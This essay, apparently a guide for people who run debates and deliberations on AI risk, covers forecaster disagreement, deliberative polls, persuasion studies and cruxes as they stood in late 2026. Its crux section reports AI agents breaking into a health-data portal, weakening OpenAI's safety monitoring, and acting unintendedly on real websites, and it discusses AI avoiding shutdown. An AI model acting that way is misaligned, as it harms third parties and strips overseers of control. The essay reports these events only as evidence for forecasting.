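Distrust probably mattered more. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups largely didn't trust each other's analyses and disagreed strongly about whose opinions to listen to. They asked nine sceptics to suppose that at least three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. Seven said their own estimates wouldn't change. One sceptic, who already found these researchers unconvincing, saw no clear reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

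The choice of participants limits what a convener can learn from the result. The sceptics had stayed below 1% through months of argument in the 2022 tournament, where Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially moved the other. The members of the concerned group were recommended for their ability to present the case for concern clearly. Both groups were very hard to persuade, and people with less settled views might converge more. The preparation was also uneven, since the sceptics got extra reading and expert sessions on the case for concern. A convener who copies the design should give each side the other's best case to read.

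### When nobody converges

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors can't disagree once their credences and their rationality are common knowledge. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, this means that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The participants in 2023 knew roughly where their opponents stood and still disagreed, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. The most doubtful condition is identical priors, since people who start from the slow pace of historical change hardly share a prior with people who start from mammal extinctions. The two groups also doubted each other's judgement.

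A group can discuss a question well and stay divided, and this may still leave some people worse off. A minister who hoped to learn whether the risk is nearer to 20% or 0.12% would have got very little help from this project. Participants got more from it, including why intelligent people give the other number and what those people expect to see first.

Being able to state the opposing case counts as success only if the statement is accurate, so organisers should ask each side whether it approves the other's summary of its case, and record the answer. If participants can state the opposing case, know that its supporters are well informed and still don't change their minds, organisers can also ask them to write down what those supporters have got wrong. If the answer is "I don't trust them", the group can discuss whose track record deserves trust, and on which questions.

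### Debates in which the speakers give numbers

A public debate is far cheaper than eight weeks of structured work and reaches many more people. Some debaters now state their credences too. On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a conversation between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on a lot (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

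Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI progress will speed up so sharply that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029. Patel summarised Erdil's credence as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as above 50%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least four, much less than the factor of 200 in the 2023 project, though that project concerned a different claim.

Spoken numbers are easy to garble, however. In the conversation Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, a lower figure with a deadline almost a year later. Patel also opened by saying that Kokotajlo thinks AI is likely to kill us all within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying he thinks people will probably lose control of AI in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, which is a different outcome and a conditional one. In Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill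 Us All?* (2024), which looked for common ground between him and Arvind Narayanan, Kokotajlo had given a 20% chance to AI killing everyone and about 70% to some sort of catastrophe. A listener could easily mistake these claims about extinction, loss of control and catastrophe for a single claim.

In a structured exchange, both men would have responded to the same written claims beforehand. They could also have tested Patel's opening suggestion that timing is the crux. In his summary, Patel also mentioned another crux, how well powerful future AIs will treat people, but gave no numbers for it. Suppose both men thought that people have a 60% chance of losing control if progress explodes before 2029 and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Erdil, who gives the explosion a 20% chance, would then put loss of control at 20%, and Kokotajlo, who gives it 55%, would put loss of control at about 38%. If their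 real estimates were much further apart than that, timing alone couldn't explain the gap, and they should spend more of the conversation on how AIs will treat people.

The debate produced predictions that people can check. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop. Another minute would have been enough to ask each of them what he will think at the end of 2027 if his prediction turns out to be wrong.

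In another recent debate, the speakers defined "doom" too late. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira asks the commentator Prakash Narayanan for his p(doom) about seven minutes in, and Narayanan answers "literally zero". They turn to defining doom nearly 18 minutes later. Narayanan also gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by 2050, which many people would call doom. When Shapira asks whether some shocking incident could change his mind, he replies that he already expects far crazier things. It is hard to tell how much they disagree about the future and how much about what "doom" means.

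A host could avoid most of these problems by sending both guests three or four written claims the day before, collecting their credences in each, and opening the show by having each guest restate the other's view.

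## Involving the public and measuring changes of mind

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or wanted it to slow down. The pollsters all worded the question differently, which may explain part of the range. The polls don't show what people expect to happen if AI keeps its present pace, or whether they would answer the same way after a weekend of hearing both sides. To find out, a convener has to bring members of the public together, ask for their credences before and after the discussion, and check that any difference is a real change of mind.

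### How a deliberative poll works

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The figures here are for the US.

1. The polling company YouGov surveyed 4,082 adults and asked whether they would like to take part in online discussions. A third of them (1,357) said yes.
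2. The organisers invited 968 of these people and kept the other 389 as a control group, which would answer both surveys but not deliberate.
3. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against 38 proposals, such as making chatbots tell users that they are talking to a bot.
4. Over a weekend, 393 people discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Each group also agreed on questions, which competing experts answered in sessions for everyone.
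5. The participants took the survey again, as did 238 people from the control group.

Among American participants, the share who thought AI has a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. If the control group's share had also risen by four points, a run of good news about AI could explain nearly all of the increase.

The sample is less random than it sounds. YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, and across the four countries fewer than one in ten of those it questioned went on to deliberate. The organisers weighted the results by age, gender and education, but could not weight for interest in AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something like it, less than a year after its release, which suggests that enthusiasts were more likely to come. The control group is also an imperfect match. Its members had also said they were interested,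 but 61% completed the second survey, while only 41% of those invited to the event attended. The participants may therefore have been keener from the start.

A convener who wants credences can keep this whole procedure and add claims about AI risk to both surveys. The control group has to give credences for these claims too.

### What recent polls on AI have asked

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run several more of these polls, mostly about rules and products. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. The lab recruited 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies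 that develop or use such systems. The lab put the results in a separate final report, and its description of the event mentions no question about how likely any harm is. With only 52 people in the Colorado sample, a share of 50% could easily be 14 points off, twice as much as in the national sample.

The following month the lab held its first Industry-Wide Forum, with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to those uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring approval before an agent completes an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about their cultural norms to agents that guess. Meta's *2025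 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. The lab has announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. A similar poll, described in the lab's *AI Wearables*, asked 300 Americans and 250 Indians about privacy and user controls.

None of these published findings is a probability. People in the 2025 forum were cautious about letting an agent handle their money, but we don't know whether they expected a costly mistake once in ten transactions or once in ten thousand. If they expected one in ten, they were asking for approval steps as protection against a common failure, but if they expected one in ten thousand, they may have wanted control for its own sake, and a more reliable agent wouldn't satisfy them. The companies could have found out by adding a question to each survey that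 asked for a probability.

### An assembly on the pace of AI

Some proposals would put a much bigger question to the public. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that the companies can't simply agree to slow down. The US and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage, and American companies use that fear as their main argument against binding rules.

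Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt in game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts, but each could leave at any moment to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so they go after hares only when they stop trusting each other. A company's choice similarly depends on its credence that its rival will slow down. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 points to the company, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. The company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that its rival will too, because 0.75 × 4 = 3.

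Anything that raises that credence makes a slowdown more likely. Landemore and Tang think raising it takes verification and a witness that every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators continuing access to their systems, but evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds won't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

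The US and Chinese governments might not trust such an assembly more than they trust each other, and the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown. But if anyone does convene one, members should say before voting on a slowdown how likely they think a catastrophe is at the present pace and at a slower one, and which findings by the evaluators would change those estimates. A member who puts the risk at 20% at the present pace and 19% at a slower one has little reason to support a slowdown, even if she is very frightened.

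*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, an article by Frazier (2026), proposes a narrower plan that would put more pressure on companies. A hundred randomly selected Americans would get a three-month briefing and then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an AI emergency, and later review whether officials kept to them. Participants' answers about evidence could be most useful for setting these limits. If most members say that a certain test result would double their credence in catastrophe, the assembly can decide beforehand what officials may do if an evaluator reports that result.

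### A talk at Harvard

Two small studies measured people's credences in an AI catastrophe before and after they heard arguments. One took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where about 180 people attended a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spent 13 minutes arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues, for example that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human values.

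The audience could answer an anonymous survey before and after the deliberation. Kestin and Soares received 129 answers to their first survey and 113 to their second, and matched the answers of 89 people who completed both. Among these 89, the average credence in AI-caused extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Most people chose the same risk range both times, but newcomers often didn't.

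| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone (including one who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections. That may be true, but only two of the ten changed their answers, and people who already know an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. Part of the pattern could also come from the survey's timing. It asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when people who had just discovered how much there is to know may have decided that they had known "a little".

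People who raised their credence also tended to become more confident, with a correlation of 0.29. Kestin and Soares treat this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. The correlation is consistent with that, but an audience swayed by a speaker's skill would probably show it too.

### An argument about music

The other study, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, was much rougher. It describes four polls of the American public, with about 570 people in total and 500 in the largest. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments for worrying about AI, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again. The mean estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

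In AI Impacts' first poll, 21 people lowered their probability after reading an argument that AI is dangerous, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about once in 80 times, so the fall was probably real. Many of those who lowered their probability had called the argument fairly compelling. This puzzled the pollsters until they considered that counterarguments were listed under each argument. When they removed the counterarguments in later polls, probabilities rose overall. However, AI Impacts was comparing separate polls and didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments.

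The arguments alone had a tiny effect. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. If nobody had really changed their mind, a gap that large between the two groups would still appear in roughly one in 15 polls.

One of the eleven "arguments" was a decoy. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI could contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was also the third worst at raising probabilities. Organisers are therefore unlikely to learn much about whether a speaker changed people's minds by asking the audience how convincing the speaker was.

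The argument from expert opinion raised probabilities least, which is odd because campaigners use it often. A reader pointed out that the argument cited experts who gave a 5% chance of extinction. Many people had started well above 5%, so they may have lowered their estimates towards that figure and ignored the point of the argument.

Answering with buttons also lowered people's answers from the start, and answering with a slider made their answers shift more in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice.

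### What can pass for a change of mind

A difference between two surveys can have several causes besides a change of mind, and each needs its own precaution.

| Cause | What to do about it |
|---|---|
| Self-selection | Invite a random sample, and ask people who decline for one credence |
| One-sided speakers | Give both sides equal time, and let half the small groups hear them in the opposite order |
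| Wish to please | Keep answers anonymous, and repeat the survey weeks later without the speaker's name on it |
| Dropout | Compare only people who answered twice, and work out the result if the missing people hadn't moved |
| Coarse ranges | Use a percentage box |
| Random wobble | Use a control group, and ask everyone who changes an answer for the reason |

Self-selection mostly affects how far a result applies to other people. People who spend an evening on a book with that title may be unusually open to its argument, so the same talk might have persuaded randomly chosen people less, or put them off.

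The two studies together show how much people's credences depend on what they hear. Credences rose at Harvard, where Soares was the only speaker, and fell in the first AI Impacts poll, where the other side had the last word. We can't infer from either result what people would think after a fair hearing. Giving each side equal time may not make a hearing fair, since whoever speaks second may have an advantage. A convener could test for this by having different groups hear the speakers in different orders.

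Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. They also led the event they were studying, which was about a book one of them had co-written. An outside evaluator would have been better placed to run the second survey, though their involvement is no reason to distrust the figures.

Of the 129 people who answered the first Harvard survey, 40 didn't answer the second, some perhaps because they weren't convinced. If all 40 had kept their initial credence, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4, so this kind of dropout could explain only part of the rise.

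Coarse ranges can also make a small change look large. The Harvard median went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Reporting the middle of each range gives a rise from 50% to 70%, three times the rise in the average. The published medians would have been the same if the person in the middle of the group had gone from 59% to 61%.

People often give a different answer when asked a second time, even if they haven't changed their minds, and it is easy to underestimate how much. After the Harvard event, 39% of people gave a different answer about the risk, only slightly more than the 35% who did so in the main AI Impacts poll after reading one short text. But 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer at Harvard raised it, compared with about 20 in every 35 in the poll. Suppose answers drift by about 10 points, up or down, without any change of mind. In a group of 89, these errors nearly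 cancel and leave an average change of about 1 point, too little to explain the Harvard rise. In a group of ten, they leave about 3 points, so the experts' fall of 4 points could easily be noise.

A control group accounts for both the wobble in people's answers and the effect of the news. A convener with 80 volunteers and 40 places can assign the places by lot, invite the other 40 people to a second event a month later, and use them as the control group until then. If the average credence goes from 10% to 16% among participants and from 10% to 13% among the people waiting, the event added about 3 points. It helps to give the control group something to do. In Field's reading experiment, the control group read an unrelated magazine article, which shows how far answers move when people have only been reading and filling in forms.

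The delayed survey should go to both groups. If participants are back at 13% a month later, and so is the control group, most of the change the organisers measured on the day was a temporary response to the mood at the event. Surveying both groups means the second event can't start until everyone has answered.

Asking participants for their reasons is the easiest way to check a reported change of mind. One person in the AI Impacts poll rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their probability from 26% to 0%. They explained that some people expect AI to turn out badly but most think it will be good for technology, which has little to do with so large a drop. An organiser who reads that explanation can set the answer aside as unclear. Otherwise, a computed average would include it as a fall of 26 points.

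### Can the public judge such risks?

Sceptics doubt that lay people can give meaningful probabilities for events like extinction, and there is evidence to support them: the public's median for AI-caused extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when researchers changed the format and added examples. A reader of the AI Impacts results argued that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected an 11% chance of extinction. The question also covered disempowerment, so the 11% didn't refer only to extinction, but it's fair to doubt that many respondents live as if they believed their answer.

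Lay people have judged technical risks well in the past. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, handled Harvard's plan for a gene-splicing laboratory in 1976, when the mayor feared a plague and scientists disagreed in public. The city appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, they let the research go ahead with safeguards much like those scientists had recommended a year earlier. Observer credits the city's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology companies that later settled there.

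The board's success is encouraging, but it had months rather than a weekend, and it chose safeguards without stating any probabilities. It might have agreed with the scientists out of deference as much as good judgement. So the example is better evidence for asking lay people what to do about a risk than for asking them how big it is. Credences from a random sample are most useful for comparisons, such as between people who want strict rules and people who don't, or between one person's answers with and without a policy.

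Others worry that asking for numbers leaves too little room to discuss values. In her August 2026 essay on everyday people and AI, Landemore calls "doomism" a terrible organising principle. She thinks people respond to a positive story they helped to write about what AI is for, in terms of their work, their children and their towns. An event that opens by asking for the probability that everyone dies may never get to those subjects. Journalists would also probably report the number and leave out the rest of the discussion.

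Disputes that seem to be about values often depend on facts. In America in One Room, the 2019 poll in Dallas, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) draws on Fishkin's account that many of these Republicans had thought immigrants paid no taxes and were a likely source of crime, and that the discussions corrected both beliefs. Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% once they understood the cost. If the organisers had asked participants what share of undocumented immigrants pay taxes, they could have seen that belief change along with the policy view instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

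The worry about crowding out is still a good reason to start with values. Participants could spend the first session on what they want from AI and what they would refuse to risk for it. At the end of that session, before hearing any experts, they could give their credences in private. A group that has said what it wants to protect will also find it easier to say which catastrophes matter.

### Moderators that are AI systems

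Trained moderators are expensive, and a poll with 400 participants needs dozens of them. Stanford's lab uses a video platform that automates much of the moderation. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who haven't volunteered to speak, steps in when someone is uncivil and takes the group through its agenda.

An AI that also talks about the subject can change what people think. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six AI models. Three-quarters of them discussed proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. After about ten minutes, 44% of the people who had discussed the proposals said their views had changed. On average, their opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of people who had deliberated with other humans, and the travel group showed no sign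 of this.

But the chats did not bring political opponents closer. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chats it was 0.03 points wider, which could be chance. Perhaps people need to meet someone who disagrees with them. Hewitt and colleagues also found no significant differences in how the six models shifted opinions. This is reassuring if the influence is good, but if the models share a bias, a convener won't discover it by trying another one. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries, and that the models tend to flatten moral differences. That is a particular concern when an AI summarises what a group has said.

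Some people don't want an AI to run a deliberation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as fact-checking, summarising arguments and spotting disruption, and randomly told them that a human or an AI would do each one. People were less interested in joining when an AI did the work, and expected the deliberation to be worse. Those who saw AI as risky were especially reluctant. This reluctance may not keep many people away in practice, since Meta's forum, where software moderated the groups, drew nearly twice the 800 participants planned. But in a deliberation about AI risk, even a mild effect would bias the result, because it would keep away people with high credences.

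A convener can reasonably let software keep time, manage the queue and translate, but people should write the summaries and ask participants what would change their credences. The invitation should state which tasks an AI will do. The credences collected from people who decline will show whether those worried about AI stayed away.

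## What evidence people ask for, and whether they update when it arrives

A survey at the end of an event can show whether the discussion changed people's credences, but not whether they will update when the evidence they asked for arrives, which may take years. The 2023 adversarial collaboration is well suited to testing this, because its 22 participants recorded how dozens of possible events would change their estimates, and some of those events have now happened.

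### What each side asked for in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely each event was, and how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if that event happened. They then calculated each person's credence in a catastrophe if the event didn't happen. Every event in this table has a 2030 deadline.

| Event (shortened) | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: credence if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: credence if yes / if no |
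|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| METR finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
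| An AI swings an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of the most famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The figures are medians of separate answers, so the numbers in a row don't always fit together.

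The sceptics mostly asked for evidence of AI doing something dangerous. Many of them doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, so a system that interfered in an election would be strong evidence to them. They also thought that killing everyone would be very hard, and would worry more if top superforecasters came to expect a technology that could do it by 2100. The concerned group mainly wanted evidence from alignment research, although a long war between major powers would also have raised its median estimate to 40%.

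METR's finding mattered to both groups, but people in the concerned group disagreed about what it would mean. One would raise their risk estimate by ten points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Another would be slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it. A third expected faster progress to increase the risk and a better policy response to reduce it, and didn't know which effect would be larger.

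The sceptics' most informative question with a 2030 deadline was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about alignment researchers. In both cases, these were people who already shared the group's views.

The median member of each group found growth of 4% a year uninformative. Participants pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear link between such growth and catastrophe. But the concerned group's most informative question was whether the world economy would grow by 15% in a single year by 2070.

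Outside the project, people usually explain their views without saying what would change them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts on its panel could make similar forecasts for very different reasons. Some attributed the boom in data centres to a financial bubble, and others to the revenue that AI agents would bring in. A fall in AI companies' share prices would mean something different to each group.

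People can also agree about what has happened and still draw different conclusions. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in July 2026, after AI had solved several open problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was confident that AI would very soon surpass professional mathematicians, and was joining OpenAI's safety team. Many of the others were optimistic about their own research, at least in the near future. In the debate Patel hosted between Erdil and Kokotajlo, one crux was how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Another year of good behaviour won't reassure someone who thinks it is no evidence about how far more powerful systems will behave.

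### Four of the cruxes in December 2026

| Crux | Main condition, by 2030 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AI is "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem | Met |
| Shutdown | Developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million, after it shows one of seven listed behaviours | Disputed |
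| METR | METR or a similar project concludes that leading AI models have all three abilities | Open |
| Alignment researchers | Three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah say their estimates have halved | Open |

In the mathematics crux, much depended on the phrase "responsible for". An AI counted as responsible for a solution if a panel judged that people had identified the key pieces by prompting it. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. The solution shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time if an external force acts on the fluid. The case with no force is still open, but the prize's official wording allows a force. The solution built on an approach that two human mathematicians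 had pioneered, and the people involved dispute who did what, so a strict panel could have decided that the key pieces were human.

In November, however, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The problem is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, so this proof meets the crux.

By their own figures, participants should hardly change their views in response to the solution. But they answered a question about 2030, and the solution came in 2026. Someone who expected a solution in 2029 to make little difference to their views might reasonably update more on one that came three years earlier, and a yes-or-no question doesn't capture that difference.

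The behaviours listed in the shutdown crux include hacking and getting around developers' attempts to restrain the system. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health-data portal, and in October OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent with their tasks. That explanation wouldn't matter here, because the criterion lists actions regardless of motive.

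The dispute is about what counts as disabling "an AI system". If stopping one running copy is enough, developers meet the condition whenever they halt an agent that has started hacking, but far fewer events qualify if they have to retire the whole model. Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites, but that restricts a model without disabling it. A sceptic who pictured engineers rushing to shut down a rogue machine probably wouldn't count a cancelled test run.

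METR did publish an alarming finding in November 2026, but it was about how much AI speeds up AI research, which is little evidence of whether a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists the report as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. No evaluator appears to have concluded that leading models have all three abilities. An agent that escapes from a test environment shows at most part of one of them.

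Two of the five alignment researchers seem unlikely to halve their estimates. Soares has since co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023, Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's present view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. That figure is conditional, so it isn't directly comparable with the 46%, but it doesn't suggest that he has halved his estimate. If neither man does so, Nanda, Ngo and Shah would all have to halve theirs to meet the criterion. The criterion also omits each researcher's starting estimate, so in 2030 the judges may have to rely on the researchers' own accounts of what it was.

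### What the LEAP panel can show

The 2023 project followed its participants for eight weeks, but LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, can follow people for years. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The first survey wave was in 2025 and the eighth in June 2026. Each wave has its own subject (the fourth was about AI research and the companies that do it), so only repeated questions can show whether anyone has updated.

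In April and May 2026, experts estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median estimate was 2050. The experts answered before most of the year's results in mathematics and before METR's report, so asking them again now would show how much those events changed their estimates.

LEAP's experts have also predicted how they will update. They gave one credence in an AI catastrophe if progress up to 2030 is slow (the median was 2%) and another if it is rapid (10%). The institute can ask them again at the end of 2030. If progress has been rapid and an expert who had said 10% for that case now says 4%, either she has updated less than she expected to or something else has reassured her. Her written explanation may show which.

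### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel has left an unusually full record of how he changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he says that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

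His main reason is how fast AI has advanced in mathematics. He argues that AI research is similar because AI companies care whether a new method works and can usually measure that, much as mathematicians can check a proof. The companies don't need AI to invent deep new theories. He concludes that AI could automate AI research while it is still poor at most other jobs, and that the automated researchers would then build systems that are good at everything.

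In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) treated whether AI could learn on the job as people do as a crux. He gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Developers could train an AI to do that, but it wouldn't be worth building a separate training programme for every small task in every laboratory. He thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years, and he called the idea that automated researchers would solve the problem first "super implausible".

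In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that AI models lack basic learning abilities. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He has instead changed his view of whether AI needs those abilities before it can automate AI research, so his update doesn't match the evidence he had asked for.

A person chooses a crux by thinking about how a claim could come true. If they later notice a route they had dismissed, that can be a good reason to update. But anyone who relied on Patel's 2025 crux would have spent 2026 watching for the wrong thing. A convener should therefore ask participants which routes they are ruling out, as well as what they are waiting for.

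One critic of Patel's new argument objected that most of the work of AI research is defining good measures of progress that an AI can't game. Patel replied with examples of measures he trusts, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These would be good cruxes if he added dates and said how much each result would change his view.

### What METR's report changed

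Patel also cites METR's report. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its use of AI.

Other forecasters changed their estimates more in response to the same report. Mowshowitz collects their reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected an AI that can take over AI research by about 2030 and now expects it in 2027. His colleague Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that benchmarks and other measures now show.

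These updates fit what the forecasters wrote in advance better than Patel's does. Their scenario *AI 2027* set out, with dates, how much AI would speed up AI research. When METR published its estimate, the forecasters could calculate that the real acceleration was about five months ahead of the scenario. That five-month figure is uncertain, because METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

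Mowshowitz thinks people updated in the right direction, but late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going, and he asks whether people really needed three METR employees to confirm it. People who had been waiting for a source outside the companies may reasonably have needed that confirmation. But people who already trusted the companies' accounts had little left to learn from METR and should have updated in the summer.

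### Predicted and actual updating

No published study appears to have asked people what evidence would change their credence in AI risk and then checked whether they updated as they had said they would when that evidence arrived. The Princeton experiment on the 1992 election compared students who learned a fact with others who only supposed it was true, so no student predicted their own reaction.

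In the 2023 project, three concerned participants lowered their estimates within the eight weeks because policymakers or the public had responded to AI risk better than they expected. These changes can be roughly compared with what the group said about future events. Its median credence was 18% if the US adopted at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030 and 28% if it didn't, which is consistent with participants lowering their estimates after a better policy response. But the median was 25% if at least 15% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem and 21% if they didn't, so more public concern would have raised the group's estimate rather than lowered it.

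The two could be consistent. If so many Americans were that worried in 2030, AI would probably have done something frightening, whereas in spring 2023 people were reacting to a new chatbot and to warnings. The medians also describe the whole group, not just the three who moved. But a facilitator who had recorded only "public concern rises" would have predicted the wrong direction.

On a call, one sceptic estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and thought the change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that the forecast must already be too low, and raised it tenfold. Later they changed it again, admitting that there was very little logic in the new number. A person whose credence is around one in a million may follow the rules of updating correctly and still have no real idea which number to write.

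People can also misjudge how surprised they will be. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated how much the sceptics would learn from each crux, using the concerned group's probability that it would happen. METR's finding rose from eighth to second place on the sceptics' list, and its median value of information was about 120 times as high. If the concerned group is right about how likely that finding is, the sceptics should expect to learn far more from it than they think.

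### How a stated crux fails

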